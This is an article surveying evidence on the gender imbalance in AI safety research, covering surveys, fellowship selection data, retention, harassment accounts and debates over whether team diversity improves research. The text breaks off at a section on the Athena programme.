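# The gender imbalance in the AI safety workforce and the efforts to change it

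## How many women work in AI safety

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Technical researchers work on the AI systems themselves. Some test models for dangerous abilities, some try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts (mechanistic interpretability), and many try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend (alignment). Governance researchers study laws, company policies and public institutions. For example, the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of GovAI, an AI governance organisation, describes research on how outsiders could check whether AI companies keep to their own safety policies, and a forecast of how many models will exceed the computing thresholds that some regulation uses.

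Much of the AI safety field grew up around effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to do the most good with given resources. EA has supplied many of the field's recruits and much of its money. People in the field post announcements on two public discussion sites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. Most of what is known about the field's gender balance comes from surveys advertised on those sites, comments on the survey posts, and reports that training programmes post there.

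Most people in AI safety are men, but the size of the majority is uncertain because nobody has taken a census. The field has no professional register to count from, and its boundaries are vague. An engineer at an AI company, for example, may spend half the week on safety and half on something else. The available figures come from one survey of alignment researchers and from some training programmes. Most are ratios of men to women, which leave out non-binary people and anyone who did not answer. A ratio of 9 to 1 means that women make up 10% of the men and women counted.

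### The AE Studio survey

The 9 to 1 figure comes from AE Studio, a for-profit company with its own alignment research programme. In spring 2024 it launched two questionnaires, one for technical alignment researchers and one for EA members who did no technical alignment work. It recruited almost all respondents by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum. The form took about fifteen minutes, and AE Studio gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. About 125 alignment researchers and 250 EA members took part. Gender was a minor item in a long list of questions about personality, moral values and opinions on the field.

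Men outnumbered women by about 2 to 1 among the EA members and by almost 9 to 1 among the alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) also describes the alignment sample as 84% male. Both figures hold if about 9% were women and the remaining 7% or so gave another answer or none, which would mean roughly 105 men and a dozen women. Even if AE Studio had drawn these people at random, a sample of that size would be compatible with a true share of women from about 6% to 17%.

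The survey's respondents were not a random sample, and one LessWrong commenter doubted that they represented the field at all. The commenter had started the questionnaire but abandoned it, partly because they thought an unfamiliar for-profit newcomer would put off serious researchers. They speculated that the people who did respond would be more junior, less involved and often not fully employed in alignment, and that the "leaders" among them would be running small or informal groups.

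AE Studio replied with what it knew about the sample. Respondents who named an employer came from about two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Redwood Research and METR. About 80% had funding for their work, about 75% had done it for more than a year, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. AE Studio also pointed out that $40 for 15 minutes works out to $160 an hour, so busy people who give to charity anyway had reason to take part.

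The list of organisations is good evidence that the respondents were not hobbyists, but weaker evidence about the mix of respondents. An organisation needs only one respondent to be listed, and Google DeepMind is not on the list. The 18% figure is based on how people described their own roles and doesn't show how large their organisations were.

If the sample leans junior, and newcomers include a larger share of women than veterans do, then the field in 2024 was even more male than 9 to 1. When a commenter from MATS, a large AI safety research fellowship, asked about the second condition, AE Studio found no major difference by experience overall. The ratio was nearer 5 to 1 with a cut-off of six months in the field, about 8 to 1 with a cut-off of one year, and about 9 to 1 with later cut-offs. AE Studio did not say which side of each cut-off these ratios describe, but it presumably meant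 the newer people. Only about thirty respondents had a year's experience or less, which at 8 to 1 means three or four women, so one more or one fewer would change the ratio considerably.

### What the training programmes report

MATS, which matches fellows with established researchers who supervise them, reported its own gender ratios in a comment on the AE Studio survey. In winter 2023–24, the ratio of men to women was 4.6 to 1 among applicants, 4 to 1 among fellows and 12 to 1 among mentors. In summer 2024, the ratio among applicants was down to 2.6 to 1, which MATS read as a sign of a large recent change in who was entering the field.

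The ratios differ because the three groups are at different career stages. Applicants want to do this work now, and fellows are the few whom mentors chose. Mentors already have a research record, so their ratio reflects who entered the field years earlier and stayed. The mentor ratio is also based on few people. MATS gave no head counts with these ratios, but 12 to 1 among forty mentors would mean about three women.

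A better balance among applicants takes a long time to reach the workforce. If a field of 100 people has 10 women and 30 newcomers join, 28% of them women, the share of women rises from 10% to 14%. Most applicants also never enter the field. According to *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, MATS's analysis of its own selection data, about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round and about 120 received offers.

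The same analysis gives some reason to doubt the summer 2024 figure. It omits cohort 6.0, for the stated reason that MATS collected no demographic data for it, and counting back two cohorts a year from cohort 10.0 in summer 2026 makes cohort 6.0 the summer 2024 one. Yet MATS has elsewhere mentioned that 719 applicants across that round and the next shared their gender. The analysis includes 517 people from the next round, which would leave about 200 for summer 2024. They may have answered an optional question, in which case the 2.6 to 1 ratio describes only those who chose to answer. Women's share of applicants to the later cohorts, which does not depend on that number, rose from 24% in winter 2024–25 to 31% in summer 2026.

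ARENA, a five-week course in London, teaches the machine-learning skills that technical safety work requires. It reports that women made up 6 of 27 participants (22%) in the round before January 2026, 10 of 29 (34%) in January and February 2026, and 7 of 26 (27%) in May and June 2026. Changes of this size are to be expected in such small groups, since each amounts to only three or four women. Over the three rounds together, women made up 23 of 82 participants, or 28%. These participants too are still entering the field. When the last round ended, six of the 26 had a confirmed full-time job in AI safety that was due to start within four months.

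There are almost no known gender figures for AI governance. GovAI had a record 74 people in its three-month fellowship in 2025, but no gender split for them is known. The same is true of SPAR, BlueDot, Talos, Pivotal and ERA, which all prepare people for work in the field, and of the staff of safety organisations and AI companies' safety teams. Four of the programmes without known figures (GovAI, ERA, Pivotal and Talos) accounted for about half of the 647 current and former fellows in a hand count of nine AI safety fellowships, which its compiler described on the EA Forum.

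The AE Studio figure covers only alignment researchers, and governance, which it leaves out, is probably less male. When MATS compared the research interests of those 719 applicants, governance leaned furthest towards women and mechanistic interpretability furthest towards men. A count that properly included governance might therefore be less lopsided, though research interests alone can't show by how much.

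### How far the skew is particular to AI safety

AI safety recruits from EA and from AI research, and it could have inherited its gender ratio from them. The 2024 EA Survey, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is a better source for EA's ratio than AE Studio's 250 respondents. Its 2,078 respondents were 68.8% men, 26.3% women, 4% non-binary and 0.9% who preferred to describe themselves. That is 2.6 men for each woman, compared with 2 in AE Studio's sample. The share of men has been roughly flat since 2018. The survey's analysts warn that nobody knows the true make-up of the EA community, and they suspect that its less engaged members are less likely to respond.

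The widest recent count of women in AI research as a whole is in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. It uses data from the company Zeki, which identifies people outside China by their visible output, such as papers and new models. In 2025, women made up 27.65% of the roughly 220,000 AI authors and inventors in the United States, and 27.43% of those in the United Kingdom. Across the 21 countries compared, the share ranged from 17.5% in Japan to 32.3% in Saudi Arabia, and in almost all of them it had barely changed since 2010.

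| Group | Date | Men for each woman | Women, as a share of men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS mentors | Winter 2023–24 | 12 | 8% |
| Alignment researchers (Berg and colleagues) | Spring 2024 | almost 9 | about 10% |
| MATS applicants | Winter 2023–24 | 4.6 | 18% |
| MATS fellows | Winter 2023–24 | 4 | 20% |
| MATS applicants | Summer 2024 | 2.6 | 28% |
| ARENA participants, three rounds (ARENA) | To June 2026 | about 2.6 | 28% |
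| EA Survey respondents | 2024 | 2.6 | 28% |
| US AI authors and inventors (Stanford HAI) | 2025 | 2.6 | 28% |
| EA members, AE Studio survey | Spring 2024 | about 2 | 33% |

The ARENA ratio treats everyone the programme did not count as female as a man. Four rows match to the decimal only by luck, given how small some of the groups are, but the figures are still close. Women make up about the same low share of recent applicants and trainees in AI safety as they do of the EA movement and of AI research in the United States.

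In early 2024, women were scarcer among people established in the field than among recent trainees. They made up about a tenth of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed and a still smaller share of MATS's mentors. The first figure comes from a volunteer survey and the second from the programme's own records, and their agreement is the best reason to take a ratio of 9 men to 1 woman seriously despite doubts about who answered the survey. AE Studio noted that such a ratio is familiar in engineering, but it is about three times as skewed as the ratio among AI authors and inventors. AE Studio thought it worth attention partly because the men and women in its sample seemed to differ on what alignment research is for. Both counts are more than two years old, and no newer count of established researchers has come to light, so it is unclear whether the 28% share of women among recent trainees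 has begun to carry through to more senior levels.

At MATS in winter 2023–24, women were 18% of applicants and 8% of mentors. Seniority may explain some of this gap, since senior people in most technical fields are more often men, but its effect looks much smaller in at least one neighbouring field. *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026) covers 15,337 papers from three leading conferences on language processing, a branch of AI. Women were first authors of 23.2% of them and last authors, usually the senior position, of 21.7%. The comparison is loose, because a first author has already published and an applicant may not have.

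## Why there are fewer women: applying, selection and staying

To become an established AI safety researcher, a person has to apply for a programme or job, get in, and then stay for some years. The share of women could fall at any of these steps. Selection is the best documented, thanks to one programme's records. The evidence on applying is mostly indirect, and the evidence on staying is largely personal accounts.

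### Applying

Technical AI safety draws on subjects in which most people are men. According to MATS, men make up about 80% of people in software engineering and physics and about 60% in mathematics, while women make up about 60% in the humanities. MATS suggested that these figures might explain why, among the 719 applicants whose research interests it compared, men were more likely than women to be interested in mechanistic interpretability and women were more likely than men to be interested in governance. Women were also more likely to be interested in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems and people can work together, but the figures explain that difference less obviously.

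The shortage of female applicants may be mostly due to the shortage of women in the subjects they come from. Women make up at least as large a share of applicants to MATS as they do of American AI research. If AI safety put women off applying much more than AI research in general does, their share at MATS should be smaller. Policy applicants, who come from fields with more women, do raise the MATS share a little.

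How people find the field could also matter. In the 2024 EA Survey, 23.7% of men but 11.3% of women named LessWrong as important in getting them involved in EA. The gap was similar for Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular in the same circles. Women more often named personal contact with EA members (52.2%, against 43.3% of men). A programme that advertises mainly on LessWrong will therefore tend to reach men. Recruitment through friends seems to work well for women, though men who know few women will mostly recruit other men.

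Participants raised that last possibility at a workshop at EAGxRotterdam, an EA conference, in November 2022. The workshop was about EA, not AI safety. About 60 people attended, some 40 of them women. Working in groups of five, they had 15 minutes to think of causes and 15 for remedies. Participants suspected that EA groups recruit too heavily from science and engineering, and that people from fields with more women, such as the social sciences, can't see how they would be useful. They also mentioned the shortage of female keynote speakers, men who dominate discussions, flirting in professional settings, and a sense that conversation is a contest over who reasons best. Some thought that constant talk of high stakes makes women doubt themselves more. The organisers, Bakker and Bos, present these ideas as hypotheses. Some participants had known about EA for only a few weeks, and the organisers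 think their own prompts influenced the answers.

One reader of the workshop report argued that EA's gender ratio could hardly change while EA recruited from male-dominated fields. Another disagreed, citing attendance records from EA London. Between 2016 and 2018, as many women as men came to a first event there, but the women were much less likely to keep coming after their first, second or third. A third reader suggested that the women and men may have come from different academic fields, which could explain part of the difference. The London records are still better evidence than a brainstorm, because they track what newcomers did. They also suggest that applying and staying are hard to separate, because a woman who gives up on EA after two meetings may never hear of an AI safety fellowship and so never apply.

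### Selection at MATS

MATS has published how many men and women applied to four recent rounds, and how many of each met the mentors' bar for selection. The pass rate is the percentage who met that bar. The table includes the small number of non-binary applicants in the totals but not in the pass rates.

| Round | Women among applicants who gave their gender | Men who passed | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
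| Winter 2024–25 (cohort 7.0) | 126 of 517 (24%) | 31 of 377 (8.2%) | 14 of 126 (11.1%) |
| Summer 2025 (8.0) | 228 of 845 (27%) | 42 of 597 (7.0%) | 12 of 228 (5.3%) |
| Winter 2025–26 (9.0) | 205 of 700 (29%) | 45 of 484 (9.3%) | 21 of 205 (10.2%) |
| Summer 2026 (10.0) | 430 of 1,373 (31%) | 76 of 918 (8.3%) | 30 of 430 (7.0%) |
| All four | 989 of 3,435 (29%) | 194 of 2,376 (8.2%) | 77 of 989 (7.8%) |

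Overall, women passed at almost the same rate as men. They did better than men in the two winter rounds and worse in the two summer rounds. Only 77 women passed, so there could still be a real difference. The figures are compatible with a pass rate for women anywhere from about a quarter below men's to about a quarter above it.

Most of the gap in this programme arises before selection, because fewer women than men apply. In the summer 2026 round, 30 women passed, a rate of 7.0%, compared with 8.3% for men. If women had passed at the men's rate, about 36 would have passed. If as many women as men had applied and the women's pass rate had stayed the same, about 64 would have passed.

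That round is also a crude test of whether reviewers are biased against women. In earlier rounds, each mentor's team reviewed its own applicants. In summer 2026 MATS centralised the early stages, had a language model screen and score the applications, and partly blinded the review. If reviewers had been biased against women and the blinding hid names, women's pass rate should have risen relative to men's. Instead, women's pass rate went from slightly above men's to slightly below, a change well within the range of chance.

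The figures have several weaknesses:

- **Missing data.** According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, people completed 5,838 applications in these four rounds. Gender is on record for only 59% of them, and the rest may have fared differently.
- **A stand-in for passing.** For the first two rounds, MATS used a proxy for meeting the mentors' bar. The last two rounds alone give much the same result, with pass rates of 8.6% for men and 8.0% for women.
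- **Qualifications.** MATS did not adjust for them. If the women who apply are stronger on average than the men, equal pass rates would conceal a bias against women. If they are weaker, equal pass rates would conceal a bias in their favour.
- **Unsigned work.** Nobody put their name to the analysis, and its commentary sometimes contradicts its tables. The text on education has the share of applicants with a bachelor's degree growing, while the table beside it has that share falling from 44% to 35%. The gender percentages do at least follow from the counts given with them.

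The doubtful ratio for summer 2024 is weaker evidence than anything in the table. If it is based on about 200 people, it covers roughly one in six of that round's 1,184 applicants.

### The dispute over hiring bias

People who argue about bias in AI safety hiring have turned to research on universities because similar figures for AI safety jobs are lacking. One such argument took place on the EA Forum in 2023, under the announcement of Athena, a mentorship programme for women in technical AI safety. Athena (2023) had listed implicit and explicit bias among the hurdles women may face. A commenter added that the evidence of women's exclusion from male-dominated workplaces seemed strong. An anonymous critic asked to see that evidence and cited a large review whose findings on hiring contradict the claim.

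Stephen Ceci, Shulamit Kahn and Wendy Williams, who started with opposing views and set out to settle their differences, spent nearly five years on that review. It covered research from 2000 to 2020 on tenure-track academics, who hold or are working towards permanent professorships. *Exploring Gender Bias in Six Key Domains of Academic Science*, a summary by the publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, gives the results for each domain. Women and men did equally well in grant applications, journal acceptances and letters of recommendation. Women had an advantage in hiring. They were at a disadvantage in teaching evaluations and pay, although the pay gap was 3.6% after adjustment for rank, field and similar factors, compared with the commonly quoted 18%.

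For computer science, the critic quoted a 2003 audit of academic hiring in the United States and Canada. Women with new doctorates applied for six jobs each and received 0.55 offers per application, while men applied for 25 and received 0.19. Taken at face value, these figures mean that men still got more offers each, about 4.8 against 3.3, and that the shortfall for women, as at MATS, came from applying less often.

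Another commenter accused the critic of coming close to cherry-picking. The commenter argued that the review's results were mixed, with parity in three domains, an advantage for women in one and an advantage for men in two, and that it did not cover sexual harassment, which prompted most gender-related complaints in EA. The critic agreed that harassment was a problem but replied that the disputed claim was about hiring.

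The evidence on academic hiring favors the critic. *Organized Dogmatism Controls the Message about Gender Bias in the Academy* (Ceci and Williams, 2026) lists seven published experiments in which academics judged identical applications under a man's or a woman's name. The application did better under the woman's name in six of them. The exception was the oldest and smallest, a 1999 experiment with 238 participants. Ceci and Williams are defending their own earlier conclusion, and one of the six experiments is theirs, but other teams ran the other five.

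It is much less clear that the finding applies to AI safety. The critic had seen no evidence on hiring by technology companies. Universities have also worked on the problem for decades. In its reply to the review, the Association for Women in Science (AWIS, 2023) argued that this work is why women reached parity, and warned that parity could slip if the work stopped. A young safety organisation with a handful of staff may never have started such work.

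Selection criteria can also favour men even when the people applying them are fair. In a commentary on the review, Garr-Schultz and colleagues described "masculine defaults", meaning habits and experience that a field rewards and that are more common among men, such as self-promotion or an early start in programming. These defaults can keep women from applying, an effect that a study of applicants would not detect. At Harvey Mudd College in California, the computer science department stopped favouring students who had programmed before and gave beginners their own introductory course. Women's share of its computer science degrees rose from 10% to 55% in less than a decade. The college made other changes at the same time, so the rise can't all be attributed to the new course.

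MATS may have had a criterion of this kind. MATS (2026) found that, over three rounds, scores on the CodeSignal coding test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors later rated the fellows, and it recommended giving the test less weight or dropping it. A reference from an AI safety organisation also helped applicants more than any other type, which favours people who already have contacts in the field. There are no known figures by gender for the test or the references, so it is only a guess that they reduced the number of women admitted.

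Family life is another reason women might not apply. According to the review, women are less likely than men to seek tenure-track posts, and earlier research attributes much of the difference to women who have children or plan to. A five-week course in London could be hard to attend for the same reason, but nobody seems to have asked the women who didn't apply.

### Staying

No study has tracked how long men and women remain in AI safety, but in American universities women leave more often. The University of Colorado Boulder (2023) reported that female full professors are 19% more likely than their male colleagues to leave academia in a given year. In its researchers' survey of more than 10,000 current and former academics, women more often felt pushed out, most commonly by a harsh workplace climate, while men were more likely to leave for an attractive job elsewhere. *Gendered hiring and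 attrition on the path to parity for academic faculty*, which used records from 2011 to 2020, found that hiring affects the share of women among American academics more than departures do. If AI safety resembles academia, keeping more women would help but would change the ratio less than recruiting more of them.

The closest survey evidence is about the EA community. In the 2024 EA Survey, men rated their satisfaction with the community at 7.24 out of 10 on average, and everyone else rated it at 6.88. On a seven-point scale of how likely they were to be involved in three years, men averaged 5.58 and everyone else 5.41. Neither gap is likely to be due to chance, but both are small. They may also understate the problem, because people who had already left because they were dissatisfied were unlikely to fill in the survey.

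#### Unwanted advances and isolation

The most specific account of how a woman's career in AI safety can suffer comes from a commenter on the Athena announcement who had worked full-time in the field for five years. She wrote that for a time it felt as if every senior researcher she approached for mentorship tried to date her instead, then avoided her after she turned him down. Most of these men were respectful, but she kept losing possible mentors this way, and she described the effect on her career as serious. Because nearly all the mentors in the field are men, a woman can't easily avoid the problem by choosing a female mentor.

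The same researcher was often the only woman at lab meetings and workshops, and very often the only woman who had not come with a husband. This didn't bother her, but she thought it could easily put others off. She also found the AI safety community much less openly hostile to women than neighbouring communities she had known, and noticed far more gender diversity among recent entrants than among people who had joined five or more years earlier.

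In 2023, an AI researcher who writes under the name Lucretia published an account of abuse. She was one of the women who had spoken to TIME magazine about sexual harassment and abuse in EA. She says she suffered abuse connected with a "pickup artist" circle that overlapped with part of the AI safety scene in Silicon Valley and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and that an AI community in Silicon Valley retaliated when she reported it. She believes this held back her career in alignment research. She describes a setting where work, housing and parties overlap, wealthy men hold much of the power, and a woman who is harmed has no HR department to turn to. She later found an AI research community in another city where she felt safe.

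This is one person's testimony, and we can't tell from it how common such experiences are. A commenter on the EA Forum took her experience seriously and suggested that male researchers in San Francisco should have training on sexual assault. But the commenter did not believe that women were at greater risk in EA than elsewhere, and worried that exaggerating the risk would keep women away. No survey has measured harassment in AI safety, so there are no figures to support either view of the risk.

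The closest thing to such a survey covers AI workplaces in general. For *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace*, Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues (2025) asked people in universities and companies about belonging, pay, misconduct and everyday slights, and received 796 complete responses. Underrepresented groups reported worse experiences than others, and the handling of misconduct was a continuing problem. The pattern of slights resembled that in wider society, which suggests that AI safety could have these problems without being unusual. The results can't be used to estimate how common these problems are across AI, because the team recruited largely through groups for women and minorities in AI, and only 239 respondents were men, in a workforce that the team puts at 78% male.

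#### The tone of online discussion

Commenters on the Athena announcement began to dispute whether arguments like theirs drive women away. One woman wrote that the long rebuttals, and a challenge to the founder to bet on the programme's success, would discourage her from starting a project in AI safety or EA. She pointed out that much AI safety work rests on forum posts and papers without peer review, and asked for the same benefit of the doubt. Her comment's score fell to −10 at one point, and she later deactivated her account. Another forum user took her departure as a sign that programmes like Athena were needed.

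The critic of the hiring claims answered that people who argue for a project should expect others to check their evidence, whatever the subject, and that lowering the standard for arguments about gender would only protect weak ones. The critic also thought that fear of being called a bigot kept most sceptics quiet, and that only two to four people on the EA Forum criticised such arguments in public. Another commenter replied that each side saw itself as the brave minority, and that supporters of diversity probably faced worse consequences for speaking up on the forum.

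The critic's standard and the woman's complaint are compatible, because a correct rebuttal can still discourage some readers, and forum users can check a claim thoroughly without challenging its author to a bet. No one knows how many women such threads put off. In the 2024 EA Survey, 16.3% of women and 19.2% of men named the EA Forum as important in getting them involved, a much smaller gap than for LessWrong. But anyone the forum had driven out of EA was unlikely to have answered the survey.

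## Whether the imbalance harms the research

A gender imbalance can be unfair to women without making the research worse. Many people in AI safety care at least as much about the effect on research, because they judge the field by whether it prevents disasters. They have offered four reasons to think the imbalance does harm: the field loses able researchers, mixed teams have better ideas, women would pursue different questions, and policy shaped mostly by men overlooks harms to women. These arguments have different premises, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

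### Lost talent

One commenter on the Athena announcement suggested a simpler case for the programme than Athena's own: AI safety needs everyone it can get, so it has a big problem if many able people feel unwelcome because of their gender. This argument would hold even if women and men had the same ideas and mixed teams did no better than all-male ones. Another commenter, who doubted that gender diversity improves research ideas, supported Athena for this reason alone.

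The argument depends on something deterring able women, and a low share of women isn't enough to show that. If women are scarce mainly because few study computer science or physics, a more welcoming field would still have few women with the usual training to recruit. Women's share of MATS applicants is close to their share of American AI researchers, which partly supports this explanation. The evidence of deterrence is more personal. Athena's founder wrote that she had relied mainly on interviews with women in alignment and EA, which revealed recurring problems, and that she wanted to keep qualified women who might otherwise leave.

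It also assumes that outreach can recover these women and that the field has room for them. MATS turns away most of its applicants. When places are fixed, an additional able woman takes someone else's place, and the field gains only the difference between what she and that person would achieve. That difference could still be large if the best researchers achieve far more than the rest. The gain is larger if funding grows with the number of good candidates, or if the woman stays long enough to supervise others, since programmes like MATS can't take more fellows than their mentors can supervise.

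### Better ideas from mixed teams

Athena claimed in its announcement that research has consistently shown diverse teams to be more innovative. Larks, an EA Forum user, checked the four sources that Athena had linked to:

- A 2014 *National Geographic* article gave examples of male researchers who had overlooked women's needs, such as in the design of drugs and seat belts. Athena had cited it for a direct correlation between women's involvement and advances in understanding. Larks found that the article made no such claim.
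- A 2008 study described a software project by seven women, who apparently scored higher than groups of men on the same course. It had no control group, and the researcher took part herself.
- Another 2008 study, of 74 people in a programme for women in science, also lacked a control group. Participants liked the programme and said it made them more likely to do science. The only concrete change of subject that Larks found in it was from biology to exercise physiology.
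- A quotation from the charity Oxfam said that women in public decision-making bring about policies that benefit women, children and families. The web page that carried it gave no supporting research.

Larks concluded that the sources had very little scientific merit. Athena had cited only the magazine article to support the claim about better ideas. It had cited the two studies to show that women benefit from all-women programmes, and the quotation to show that women in government change policy.

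One reader replied that the seat-belt example might be relevant after all. The reader said the researchers might never have thought to ask about pregnant women, and that mostly male AI safety teams could have similar blind spots, given that half the people AI affects will be women. The founder said she regretted emphasising the papers, and that she had meant them as extra insight, not as proof.

#### Larger studies of teams

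Athena could have cited better evidence. *Gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) analysed 6.6 million medical papers published since 2000. Among teams of more than six authors, a mixed team's paper had a 10.2% chance of being among the year's 5% most cited, compared with 8.9% for a same-gender team's. Mixed teams were also more likely to write a novel paper, meaning one that cited unusual combinations of journals (48% against 44%). Both advantages grew as teams approached an even gender split.

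With so many papers, chance is an unlikely explanation, but gender may not be the cause. The mixed teams also had more varied expertise, larger networks and members from more countries. When Yang and colleagues adjusted for these differences, the advantage shrank but did not disappear. Well-run teams may also find it easier to attract both men and women.

Results from language processing, which is much closer to AI safety than medicine is, look less favourable. *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* covers 14,004 co-authored papers in that field. Citations over two years peaked where one gender made up about 10% of a paper's authors, then fell as teams became more balanced. The analysis used a diversity score, B, which is 0 for a single-gender team and 0.5 for an even split. Leaving out the terms for other influences, the fitted curve is:

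ln(citations + 1) = 0.844B − 2.288B²

The curve peaks at B = 0.184, or roughly one woman among ten authors, or one man among ten. For teams with one member of the other gender, it gives these differences from a single-gender team:

| Authors | Share of the minority gender | B | Difference in citations + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | −14% |
| 3 | 33% | 0.44 | −7% |
| 4 | 25% | 0.38 | about −1% |
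| 5 | 20% | 0.32 | +4% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.18 | +8% |

The peak doesn't support the 9 to 1 ratio in alignment research, because it describes single teams, not a whole field. Most of these papers also had only two to four authors, too few for a 10% minority. One person is less than 15% of a team only when it has at least seven authors. Large teams tend to get more citations anyway, and the analysis adjusted for size only by separating teams of six or more from smaller ones. Some of the apparent benefit of a small minority may therefore come from having many authors.

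Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact*, also found that citations rose and then fell as gender diversity increased, in more than 130,000 mostly biomedical papers. They separated the authors who led each project from those in supporting roles. Diversity among leaders was associated with fewer citations in small teams and made no clear difference in large ones, while diversity among supporting authors was associated with more citations in teams of any size. Two of the researchers had also worked on the language-processing study, so the two results aren't fully independent.

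The broadest evidence suggests that the average effect is close to zero. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, combined 615 reports on many kinds of teams, using preregistered methods. The correlation between performance and demographic diversity, such as gender or age, was 0.014, which accounts for about 0.02% of the variation in performance. The true correlation may be even lower, because significant negative results seemed less likely to be published. Nearly half of the studies were about management teams, which limits how far the findings apply to research. But *Revisiting the Effects of Gender Diversity in Small Groups on Divergent Thinking* describes a similarly mixed record for creativity, with positive, negative and null results.

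#### A mix of disciplines

One commenter on the Athena announcement, also sceptical that gender diversity has a direct benefit, suggested it might help indirectly. Women more often specialise in biology, psychology and the life sciences, so recruiting them might bring in expertise that computer scientists lack. Another sceptic agreed but said Athena should then favour applicants from those fields. Athena had welcomed non-traditional backgrounds and interdisciplinary work, though it asked for some research or technical industry experience.

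Some evidence supports this version. In research and development teams, Wallrich and colleagues found a somewhat stronger link between diversity and performance (0.058), mainly for job-related diversity, such as differences in members' functions. Specht and Crowston (2022), in *Interdisciplinary collaboration from diverse science teams can produce significant outcomes*, studied 22 scientific working groups and found that diverse groups had greater output because their work was more interdisciplinary, though their members tended to be less satisfied. If the benefit comes from mixing disciplines, AI safety could get it by recruiting psychologists of either gender. This would probably bring in more women, but the research would improve because of the recruits' training in psychology.

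### Different priorities

Women might improve the field by choosing different problems, even if they were no better at solving the current ones. AE Studio suggested this after comparing the men and women in its survey of alignment researchers. Women were slightly less likely to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI systems rather than coexisting with them. They were also more likely to want a multidisciplinary field, and slightly less likely to think that researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics, physics, engineering or a similar field. AE Studio suggested that the field could deliberately recruit more well-qualified women.

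The sample is too small to support much of this. It included only about a dozen women, so one woman changing her answer would move the women's result by about eight percentage points. Even if the sample had been random, a gap between a dozen women and just over 100 men would have to reach roughly 30 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, and a slight difference is far below that. With so few women and many questions in the survey, some gaps would appear by chance.

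One of these views, that alignment should be more multidisciplinary, was common in the field despite the imbalance. More than 55% of alignment respondents agreed with it. Even if every woman agreed, about half of the men must have too.

MATS noticed that the difference over control and coexistence matched the interests of its own applicants, among whom women were more drawn to cooperative AI. That makes a real difference more plausible, but people can want to study cooperation without rejecting control. And the imbalance harms research only if the neglected work is more valuable than the work researchers would give up to do it, which a survey of opinions can't settle.

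The woman who had worked in AI safety for five years agreed with Larks that the studies were weak, and relied on her own experience, including several years of advising junior researchers. She thought the value of different perspectives depended on where a research topic fell on a spectrum from "fundamental" to "applied". Fundamental work is about how to understand and control AI behaviour at all, and includes interpretability, decision theory and the science of deep learning. She thought a researcher's background made no real difference there. Applied work deals with how AI affects people, and she thought varied life experience could help a lot with it.

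One of her applied examples was training a model on feedback from people with different preferences. Someone has to decide whose preferences count and how to combine them, and a team of similar people may not notice that it has made a choice. Another example was designing meaningful evaluations. A team that tests a model only for problems its members can imagine may miss problems that other people would encounter.

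Her distinction answers part of Larks's objection. Larks doubted that understanding women would help with interpretability, and she would agree, but the seat-belt example has a fairly close parallel in evaluations. AE Studio's respondents were most enthusiastic about these two approaches, so by her account background would matter for one of the field's favourites and not the other. Mechanistic interpretability was also the topic that leaned furthest towards men among MATS applicants. The imbalance may therefore do little harm to the ideas in the most male part of the field, though it could still lose talented women. She offered the distinction as a judgement from experience, and nobody seems to have tested it.

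### Representation in policy

Athena also argued that governments will need a diverse range of AI experts, because policy will otherwise reflect the one type of person who advises on it. In *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK's AI Safety Summit*, published the week of the November 2023 summit, Swali (2023), a researcher at the London policy institute Chatham House, made the related objection that discussion had centred on catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted weapons, and drawn attention away from everyday harms to women. The summit's published programme mentioned "global inequalities" but not gender.

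Some of the harms she listed were already happening. Recruitment systems had recommended fewer women for jobs, and models that predict liver disease were more likely to miss it in women. She also expected more capable AI to worsen deepfakes and online sexual harassment. Other examples fell within the summit's subject, such as biological weapons, which can damage fertility and reproductive health and so affect men and women differently. She wanted the summit to consider gender under each type of risk, and she wanted AI developers to adopt feminist principles for collecting data.

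Someone who defines AI safety as the prevention of severe harm could answer that biased hiring software is a real problem, but one for other specialists to handle. Swali rejected that division of labour, and thought decision-makers should not put abstract, existential risks ahead of harms people already suffer. They disagree about what AI safety should cover, and counting men and women can't settle that question. The weapons example avoids the dispute because a gap in planning for a biological attack would matter under either definition.

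Her argument is also about what policymakers discuss, not who they are. A team could study or ignore harms to women whatever its gender balance. The argument supports recruiting women only if one assumes that they would put these subjects on the agenda more often than men would.

Evidence from language processing gives that assumption some support. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity' (2026)* reports that women are 40% of the researchers listed under the keyword "bias", 34% under "ethics" and 30% under "fairness". Women were 22% of all authors in the language-processing papers whose citations peaked at a 10% minority. The comparison is rough, because those papers go back to 1979, when the field may have had fewer women. It also doesn't explain why women work on these topics. Some may choose them, while others may find it harder to enter the rest of the field.

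Male AI experts were also more optimistic about AI than female experts in surveys from 2024. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 63% of the men but only 36% of the women in its expert sample expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The gap was smaller among American adults overall, with 22% of men and 12% of women expecting a positive effect. Women in the general public were still more negative than men in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026).

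If a government drew its advisers from experts like these, the gender ratio would affect the advice it received. In a group with nine men for each woman, about 60% would expect a positive effect, compared with about 50% in an evenly split group. The difference could be smaller among AI safety researchers, because many of them, including men, entered the field out of worry about AI. The surveys don't show whether men's or women's forecasts are better, so they support hearing from more women but don't show that the advice would be more accurate.

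## Programmes for women and their results

Several organisations run programmes to bring women into AI safety or help them stay. These range from evening meetups to ten weeks of supervised research. Some organisers have published how many people took part and how much they liked it, but none seems to have compared participants with similar people who did not take part.

### Athena

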